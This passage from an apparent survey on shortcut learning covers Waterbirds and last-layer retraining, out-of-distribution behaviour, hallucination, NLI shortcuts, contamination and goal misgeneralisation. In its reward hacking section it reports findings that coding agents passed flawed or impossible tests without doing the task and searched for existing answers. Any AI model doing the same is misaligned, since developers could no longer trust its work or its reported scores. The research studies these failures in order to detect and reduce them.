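Another obstacle is that a group needed for retraining may be missing from the data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. They therefore digitally added patches to some malignant images in the balanced set used for retraining and in the test set.

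| Lesion | Original network | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |

Retraining caught many more malignant lesions, but false alarms on benign lesions without a patch rose from about 6% to 22%. The original network had missed about 35% of malignant lesions with or without a patch, so the patch was probably not the main cause of those misses. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, and balancing the data would also have made the network more likely to classify lesions as malignant. The 98.6% figure may be misleading too, because every patch on a malignant image was added digitally and the new layer could have learned to recognise the editing.

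Le and colleagues then examined individual units in the layer before the last. Some responded mainly to the patch, and retraining the last layer switched them off. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can only change the weight given to a whole unit, so it cannot keep the third kind's response to lesions while removing its response to patches. The evidence comes from heat maps of selected units, which show only roughly where a unit responds.

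The two features are more likely to remain separate when the training data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, different units then encoded the XOR and the shortcut, so a new last layer could choose between them. If the data contained very few exceptions, a new last layer would have little separation between the features to use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the best constant guess

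A common belief is that networks give arbitrary and overconfident answers to inputs far from their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs usually drifted towards one fixed value, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input:

f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

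The best constant is the single output that minimizes the ERM objective when the network ignores its input. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average training label. In Waterbirds, about 77% of the training images show landbirds, so a network that had drifted all the way to the best constant would predict "landbird" with 77% confidence for every image. With ten equally common labels, it would give each one a probability of 10%.

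Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions.

| Training data | What changed in the test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photographs of objects) | increasing levels of noise and other corruption |
| ImageNet, 200 categories | sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome (product pictures) | photographs, clip art and paintings |
| BREEDS living-17 (living things) | new subtypes of the same categories |
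| BREEDS non-living-26 (objects) | new subtypes of the same categories |
| Amazon reviews (text) | different reviewers |
| SkinLesionPixels (skin images) | patients from other countries |
| UTKFace (faces labelled with age) | increasing blur |

The experiments used three loss functions: cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and a loss for networks that predict both a number and its uncertainty. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, a simple classifier was trained to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier scored 0.5 if it couldn't tell the two apart and 1 if it always could. Test sets with higher scores tended to produce network outputs closer to the best constant output. This held across images and text and across several network designs.

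The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only the test reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about those anyway. The results with the third loss function help rule out the possibility that unfamiliar inputs merely make all outputs smaller. If they did, the predicted uncertainty would have shrunk too, but it grew, as it should if the outputs were moving toward the best constant.

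The explanation lies in how each layer processes its input. A layer multiplies the incoming features φ by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, called biases:

output of layer = σ(Wφ + b)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. In a trained network, W responds strongly to only a limited set of directions. Features of familiar inputs lie largely along those directions, while features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so Wφ is smaller. The loss accumulates from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured both effects in networks for digits, small photographs and ImageNet. They also calculated what the remaining layers would output from the biases alone, and the result was close to the best constant.

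In the Waterbirds dataset, 23% of the birds are waterbirds, which corresponds to an output bias of −1.2. If a familiar waterbird adds a signal of 4, the total is 2.8 and the network assigns "waterbird" a probability of 94%. If the signal shrinks to 0.5, the total is −0.7 and the probability falls to 33%. With no signal, the probability is 23%.

The supporting theory covers deep ReLU networks trained with infinitely small steps. In wide, deep networks, training makes each weight matrix respond almost entirely to a single direction. If an unfamiliar input falls outside that direction at any layer, the output is small. If one bias is added at the end, it depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore approximates the best constant prediction only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

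Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial versions of handwritten digits were less familiar than ordinary ones by their measure, but the network's outputs were further from the best constant. Its internal signals grew instead of shrinking, perhaps because the procedure that makes adversarial examples pushes those signals in directions the weights respond to. Something similar happened without an adversary when scattered pixel noise on the face pictures made the network predict higher ages. The researchers suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

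If that is right, the noise triggered a shortcut. The default guess appears only when the internal signals are weak, and a familiar-looking cue produces a strong signal even when it is misleading. A picture of a waterbird in a forest contains nothing new to a Waterbirds network, because its training images included thousands of forest backgrounds and more than a thousand waterbirds. In the invented example, the forest contributes its full −3, and nothing moves the network's output towards the default.

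### Rewarding a network for abstaining

The default guess can be useful if a developer arranges for it to be a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for every possible action: +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong label and 0 for abstaining. The network then took the action with the highest predicted reward. If the probability of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when

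p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−4) > 0, which means p > 0.8

Suppose a network predicts the reward for each possible answer, where a correct label earns 1, a wrong label earns −4 and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. A network whose predictions drift towards these values will abstain, because abstaining has the highest predicted reward.

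In tests on CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, a network that predicted rewards abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the reward-predicting network outperformed the classifier by more as the shift grew. It came fairly close to a third system that had labelled examples from the shifted data.

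The standard classifier was a weak baseline because abstaining was never the best action during its training. A developer could have added a simple rule that it answer only when its confidence was above 80%. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available, and they used it to show how the choice of loss function affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

The same rewards would not stop a network from following a wrong cue. Suppose a network classifies Waterbirds images only by their background. It is right on 95% of the training images, so it learns to expect a reward of 0.95 − 4 · 0.05 = 0.75 for the label that matches the background, and it always answers. On a test set with the backgrounds split equally, its average reward would be 0.5 − 4 · 0.5 = −1.5, compared with 0 if it always abstained.

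### Confidence thresholds and detectors

Answering only when confidence is high enough is called *selective prediction*. It works well if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But calibration is an average over a set of inputs, so a calibrated network can still be wrong on every input in part of that set. The background-only network gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time on held-out images, so it is perfectly calibrated there despite getting every minority image wrong. On the balanced test set, its accuracy is 50% but its confidence is still 95%. No confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

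A standard fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all scores by one number chosen to make confidence match accuracy. Dividing by 10, for instance, would lower inflated confidences. Kang and colleagues used temperature scaling for the system with access to labelled examples from the shifted data. With two labels, however, the method doesn't change how the images rank by confidence, so it cannot separate a misclassified waterbird on land from a correctly classified landbird.

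*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to flag inputs that belong to none of the training categories, so that the system can reject them. *WeShort* (Lin, 2022) compared several detectors on networks trained on ImageNet, using pictures of plants, animals, scenes and textures from other collections as the unfamiliar inputs. (The "shortcut" in that paper is a connection between layers, not a misleading cue.) The table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

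| Detector | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Energy (combines the scores of all labels) | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| ODIN (rescales scores and slightly alters the input) | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| ReAct (cuts off unusually strong internal signals) | 30.8% | 75.2% |
| ReAct with WeShort | 26.5% | 67.2% |

Lower average confidence on unfamiliar inputs is a poor safeguard by itself. In these 2022 figures, a detector based only on the highest label probability missed nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar pictures. ReAct did far better on ResNet-50 but was the worst detector on the vision transformer, so a developer cannot assume that a detector that works on one network will work on another. ReAct's success on ResNet-50 also suggests that some unfamiliar inputs produce unusually strong signals in parts of the network, even if signals shrink overall.

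Shortcuts make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar inputs that contain the shortcut feature but no core feature from those that contain neither. For a network trained on Waterbirds, a photograph of an empty lake would be of the first kind. It resembles the training pictures of waterbirds except that it has no bird, so a detector is more likely to accept it as familiar.

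A waterbird on land belongs to one of the training categories, so by the usual definition a detector should not reject it. Detection can therefore protect a network from pictures without birds, but not from pictures of birds in misleading places.

### Language models that do not decline

A language model can write that it can't answer, without a special output for abstaining. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what such models do instead when they lack the facts to continue. They described three fallback behaviours: repeating earlier text, rephrasing it or following a fixed pattern (*degenerate text*), and inventing plausible but false facts (*hallucination*). None of these is a useful fallback, because the model neither gives a right answer nor indicates that it lacks one.

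The researchers created uncertainty by asking for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They used 95 such questions, 100 list questions whose answers came from Wikipedia, short biographies of well-known and obscure people, and questions about invented people. They tested models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and classified each item as correct, repeated or hallucinated.

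Smaller models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers but also more hallucinated ones. On questions about fictional people, where no answer could be right, the share of hallucinated answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained. Training models for longer had a similar effect to making them larger.

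Within a single answer, this order reversed. A model typically listed correct facts first, then invented some, and finally began to repeat itself. Choosing words more randomly reduced repetition but increased hallucination, which is harder for readers to notice.

Pythia models still invented facts when Ivgi and colleagues removed the demand for 25 items, and the average rose from 2.9 invented facts per list in smaller models to 6.2 in larger ones. A question about an invented artist has the same form as one about a real artist, and that form alone may prompt a list of plausible titles. This case resembles the misleading background more than the unfamiliar picture, because most of the input looks normal.

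Training models to follow instructions generally increased hallucination further. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was a partial exception. After this training, it more often stopped early or changed the subject, but its factual claims were about as likely to be false as before.

Asking for caution did not reliably help either. When the researchers told instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them invented more facts than before. The researchers gave models without instruction training three sample lists that ended with a change of subject. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often changed the subject too, which suggests that they could stop when the prompt included examples of stopping. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ivgi and colleagues left open whether further training on human preferences could teach models to decline.

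## Shortcuts in language models and AI agents

The Waterbirds network learned from one label per picture. A language model learns in several stages, each with a different training signal. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge and varied collection of text. For a text with tokens t₁ … t_n, the loss is

−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A language model is trained to predict the next token, so each token is the label for the text before it. Anything in that text that helps with the prediction can become a cue, including wording, sentence structure and layout. Training on varied text weakens cues that work in only one kind of document. But because a document has no single label, developers cannot easily sort the training data into majority and minority groups, which makes the remaining cues harder to find.

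Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. Much of this is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A weakness in the scoring can act as a shortcut feature, because answers that exploit it score highly but are not reliably good. The model also produces its own training examples at this stage, so it can find shortcuts that no dataset contained.

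In one harmless case, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the research institute MIRI, explains that the habit spread because OpenAI used some of the high-scoring answers to train later models. OpenAI's *Where the Goblins Came From* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

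### Word overlap

A well-known shortcut in language models comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

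The MultiNLI training set contained 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contained a negation, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut. The other 128 make up about 5% of all these examples, the same share as the minority images in Waterbirds.

McCoy and colleagues wrote a stress test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words gives the right answer for only half of them. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which had first been trained on general text. All four scored well on the ordinary MultiNLI test, but on the HANS pairs where the rule fails, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Other research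 had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed and did not use it. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe.

### Shortcuts or memorised test items

Most current language models answer such questions without special training on the task. That removes one source of shortcuts but adds another explanation for a high score, *contamination*, which means that the test items were in the pretraining text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, separated the two explanations by corrupting test items for eight language models. They deleted every noun, for example, which leaves many items that people can hardly label. They then calculated how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained:

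R = 100 · (corrupted accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 70% has an R of about 65.

Corruption also made some models give nearly every item the same label. With the nouns removed from the MultiNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Where they could, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest, which raised that model's R from 22 to 49.

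If models had memorised the items, they should do no better than chance on corrupted items they had never seen. If they used shortcuts, they should still do well on new items that contain the same cues, but lose that advantage when the corruption removes the cues. The researchers therefore had two other language models write new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Some items imitated MultiNLI, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives R for each model.

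| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | Adversarial NLI, no nouns | New MultiNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MultiNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
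| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Annotators' habits made words like "not" and "never" strong cues in MultiNLI. Deleting nouns leaves these words in place, and all eight models then kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes the cue words, and the advantage reversed. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the models had seen none of the MultiNLI-style items.

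The researchers also searched OLMo's public pretraining data for the original test items. They found many of the source passages but few of the hypotheses, and models did no better on corrupted items whose premises were in the data. The search covered only exact copies in the data for an earlier version of OLMo. The new items are also limited because most had a single human annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

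Although the models relied on cues, they could do the task without them, answering 93% to 98% of intact cue-free items correctly. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had the smallest gap between MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI, but the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

### Learning the habits of a question generator

New test questions can still be contaminated if they come from a program whose earlier output is public. CLADDER, a program from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which and gives some probabilities. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with it and found that a model could answer many of them with simple rules. For instance, comparing the first two probabilities was often enough to decide whether a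 treatment raises the chance of an outcome. A random forest, a much simpler classifier, reached 87% accuracy using only surface features of the text.

When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal links, five frontier models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities the calculation needed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a separate test with similar questions, frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing.

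Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its output on the web. The evidence for exposure is circumstantial, because the companies do not publish their training data. A version of OLMo that had probably never seen CLADDER also scored 64% on the intact questions, so a score somewhat above 50% does not by itself indicate exposure. The deletions give better evidence that the models did not need the causal description, regardless of where they learned to answer without it.

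### Sentence structure and subject

Language models can also use sentence structure as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sequence of parts of speech for each type of fact. For example, statements linking places to countries all had one structure, and statements linking works to genres had another. The researchers then tested the models on the same facts with the structures swapped.

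The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual structure but only 40% in another. If it had simply memorised that "Paris" goes with "France", the structure would not have mattered so much. The model still gave the original fact 93% of the time when key words were replaced with their opposites and the structure was kept.

The paper's most striking example, a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", overstates the effect. When the researchers filled the usual structures with random words, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the original fact only 13% of the time. Results for models without the special training were also mixed. In a test on tweet sentiment with synonyms substituted into the prompts, changing the structure lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 85% to 48% but did not change Llama-4-Maverick's.

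### Unstated constraints

When a language model gives everyday advice, a cue in the question can outweigh a fact that the question leaves unstated. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, the short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, note that a model might answer "drive" because it has taken the car into account, or because it favours driving in all such questions. To distinguish these explanations, they wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch that needs a vehicle to move it with a lamp that doesn't.

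Let p_A be how often a model chooses the option that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it chooses that option when the constraint is absent. Its selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always answers "drive" has a perfect p_A and a selectivity of zero.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
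| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models tested applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. A test containing only questions where the constraint applies would therefore have overrated every model. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first on such a test, although it ranked fourth in selectivity. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which people largely agreed.

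In a separate experiment on seven models with public weights, they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

In all seven models, s fell with distance along much the same curve as in questions about walking to a coffee shop. The need for the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, whereas in a model that treated the car as decisive, s would stay negative at every distance. Six models still answered "walk" at short distances. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, where s was only 0.9, and the need for the car lowered s by about 2.5.

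Extra instructions rarely helped. Asking GPT-5.4 to start by listing the necessary conditions left p_A almost unchanged and raised p_R by 0.05. Only one of twelve planned comparisons between prompts showed a reliable improvement, a 0.04 gain in selectivity for DeepSeek R1.

### Shortcuts planted in reasoning traces

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model uses these steps to predict the next token, so they can contain cues of their own. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small six-layer models on arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, a model finds 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. One model read the whole trace of previous steps, while the other read only the subproblem it was working on.

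The researchers then planted a shortcut in the training traces. In one experiment, a value from an earlier step always equalled the final answer, so a model could copy it instead of calculating. In another, whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the trace revealed what it was. Across six such experiments, the model that read whole traces was right on at least 99.7% of new examples from the same source. When the planted rule no longer held, its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and 70% to 99% of its answers matched the rule. The other model, which could not see the planted cue, kept an accuracy of at least 86%.

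Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to a preference for short rules. They prove that if a rule using the whole trace fits the training data and is shorter than any rule using only the current subproblem, that rule will give a wrong answer to at least one training subproblem when it appears alone. Large pretrained models may behave differently from these small ones, and their traces contain no deliberately planted cues. Still, the result shows that training a model on correct steps is not enough to make it compute them. This is separate from whether a model's stated reasoning names the cue it used.

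### Goals learned by proxy

An *agent* is a system that takes a series of actions, such as moving through a game or editing files. When an agent relies on a shortcut, it may carry out the wrong task competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

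In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. Formally, the agent's actions must be more probable under a mix of policies that each pursue some reward than under a mix of arbitrary policies.

The usual score can make the failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because many coins lay on its path.

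Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was also enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Other games needed more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

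A proxy can also be a useful step towards the reward. In another maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless.

### Reward hacking

The CoinRun reward was correct, and the shortcut failed only when the coin moved. In *reward hacking*, the scoring is faulty, and the model earns a high score without doing the intended task. For instance, a coding model might be rewarded for passing a set of tests without fixing the bug they were meant to check for. Such behaviour can succeed throughout training, and it would also score well on a held-out test with the same scoring.

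*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language-model agents exploited flaws in tasks that required tools. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. The comparison suggests that the reinforcement learning increased reward hacking, but it covers only one family of models. The survey also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate.

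Detecting reward hacking is difficult when an honest solution could earn the same score. METR, an evaluation organisation, looked for cases in OpenAI's o3 by reading its unusually high-scoring runs (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It found many more when it read every run on the affected tasks, because many attempts at reward hacking had failed and so had not raised the score. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by altering the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by departing from them. For example, a test might require an answer of 5 where the instructions imply 4.

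Newer models still fail tests of this kind. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that on impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%. A prompt against hacking lowered these rates to 37.5% and 20.0%. But in results that MIRI reproduces, the hacking rate rose from 80% to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

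In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult programming tasks in an environment from which the solutions had been carefully removed. Nearly every model still searched for an existing answer at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks and after a genuine attempt had stalled. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut", acquired in training environments where such searches had succeeded. That would explain why models kept searching where there was nothing to find, but Gui did not have access to their training. Some of the searches Gui counted could also have been ordinary engineering work.

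### Whether robustness comes with competence

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that failures like these occur on tasks that models have not yet mastered. They propose that once a question is easy for a model, it stays easy however it is worded, so models will become robust as they improve, and robustness needs less separate attention.

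One study tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrasing, different sample answers, random extra characters or a different setting for randomness. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where every model was right 95% to 97% of the time, models gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81% to 94% of the questions. If errors were random, a model with 96% accuracy would be right on all 24 versions of only 0.96²⁴ ≈ 38% of the questions.

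The correlation is strong and also appeared in a separate collection of ten datasets about tables. The comparison with random errors is less informative because some questions are harder than others, so a model that always fails the same few questions will beat that baseline without being especially robust. Competence did not fully explain consistency. Two versions of GPT-OSS differed by one percentage point in accuracy on a reading test, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

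A more important limit is that all 24 versions keep the question's meaning. Rewording tests whether a model answers consistently, but a model using a shortcut can be consistent too. A model that always recommends driving would answer every paraphrase of the car-wash question correctly. Only a change that reverses the correct answer, such as replacing the couch with a lamp, would expose the shortcut. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to changes in meaning, deliberate attacks or tool use, and they tested no closed models.

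Other results partly support their view. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than people on the paired questions, and Gui found few attempts to hack the reward on easy tasks. The two Claude models that never hacked the reward in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also completed more than 86% of its tasks, though the models' training may explain both the lack of hacking and the high completion rate.

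But some failures persist in capable models on questions that people find easy. Li and colleagues tested models available in July 2026 and found that the remaining errors were concentrated in questions where an object has to be at the destination. On those questions, the models satisfied the constraint 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other type of constraint. GPT-5.4 satisfied it 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

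## Methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

Ordinary training minimises average error, so to stop a model from relying on a shortcut, a developer has to add information about where the shortcut fails. Methods differ mainly in how much of this information they need. The most demanding methods need a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training example. Others need only the source of each example, and some use the mistakes of an earlier network instead of group labels.

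### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group the model handles worst. As Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, define it, training looks for the model h that minimises

max over known groups G of R_G(h)

where R_G(h) is the average loss on group G. A rule based only on the background has a low average loss on Waterbirds but a very high loss on waterbirds on land, so this objective rejects it.

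Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced Waterbirds to test this method, did not train on the worst group alone. In their procedure, each group g has a weight q_g, and every step updates first the weights and then the network's parameters θ:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1
θ ← θ − α · Σ_g q_g · ∇L_g

L_g is the current loss on group g, α is the learning rate, and η controls how quickly the weights shift. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.6, with η = 0.5, their weights after one step are 0.33 and 0.67. If the losses stay the same, the weights after the next step are 0.20 and 0.80.

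A model tends to do worse on new examples from a small group than its training loss on that group suggests. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an adjustment for this that adds C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples. With C = 1, the adjustment adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Adding a constant does not change a group's gradient, so the only effect is to give the smaller group more weight.

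Group DRO, like upweighting, can fail when a large network memorises the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large weights and stopped training early.

### The cost in average accuracy

The table shows results that Bayat and colleagues collected for ordinary training, group DRO and Just Train Twice, which is described below and uses no group labels in training. For all three methods, the developers used group labels in the validation data to choose the final model.

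| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group | MultiNLI: average | MultiNLI: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | no | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | yes | 90.2% | 86.5% | 93.1% | 88.3% | 80.6% | 73.4% |

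Group DRO nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by 7.1 points. As with last-layer retraining, the network stops using a cue that is usually right, which matters most when the bird is small or hard to see.

Whether group DRO lowers average accuracy in practice depends on how often the cue fails. In an invented example, ordinary training gives 99% accuracy on majority examples, where the cue holds, and 75% on minority examples, where it fails, while group DRO gives 91% and 88%. If 5% of the examples are in the minority, the averages are about 98% for ordinary training and 91% for group DRO. Group DRO has the higher average only when the minority share exceeds about 38%. A developer who expects the training proportions to hold in use would be giving up average accuracy to protect against a change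 that may not happen.

The cost is not inevitable. On CivilComments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 69.5% to 73.8% and the average from 83.1% to 84.2%.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Sometimes nobody has labelled the cue, but the developer knows that the data come from several *environments*, such as different hospitals. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features that have the same relationship with the label in all of them. It splits the model into a part Φ that extracts features and a classifier w that uses them, and then solves

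minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment e

This is hard to solve directly. The practical version lets Φ produce the score itself, reduces w to a single number that multiplies the score, and penalises any environment in which changing that number would help:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Suppose two hospitals supply equal amounts of data. A shortcut matches the label in 90% of cases at the first hospital and 80% at the second, while a core feature matches it in 75% of cases at both. Each feature is +1 or −1, and the model multiplies it by a weight. With the logistic loss, the best weight for a feature that matches the label with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The core feature's best weight is 1.1 at both hospitals, but the shortcut's is 2.2 at the first and 1.4 at the second, so no single weight for the shortcut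 is best at both.

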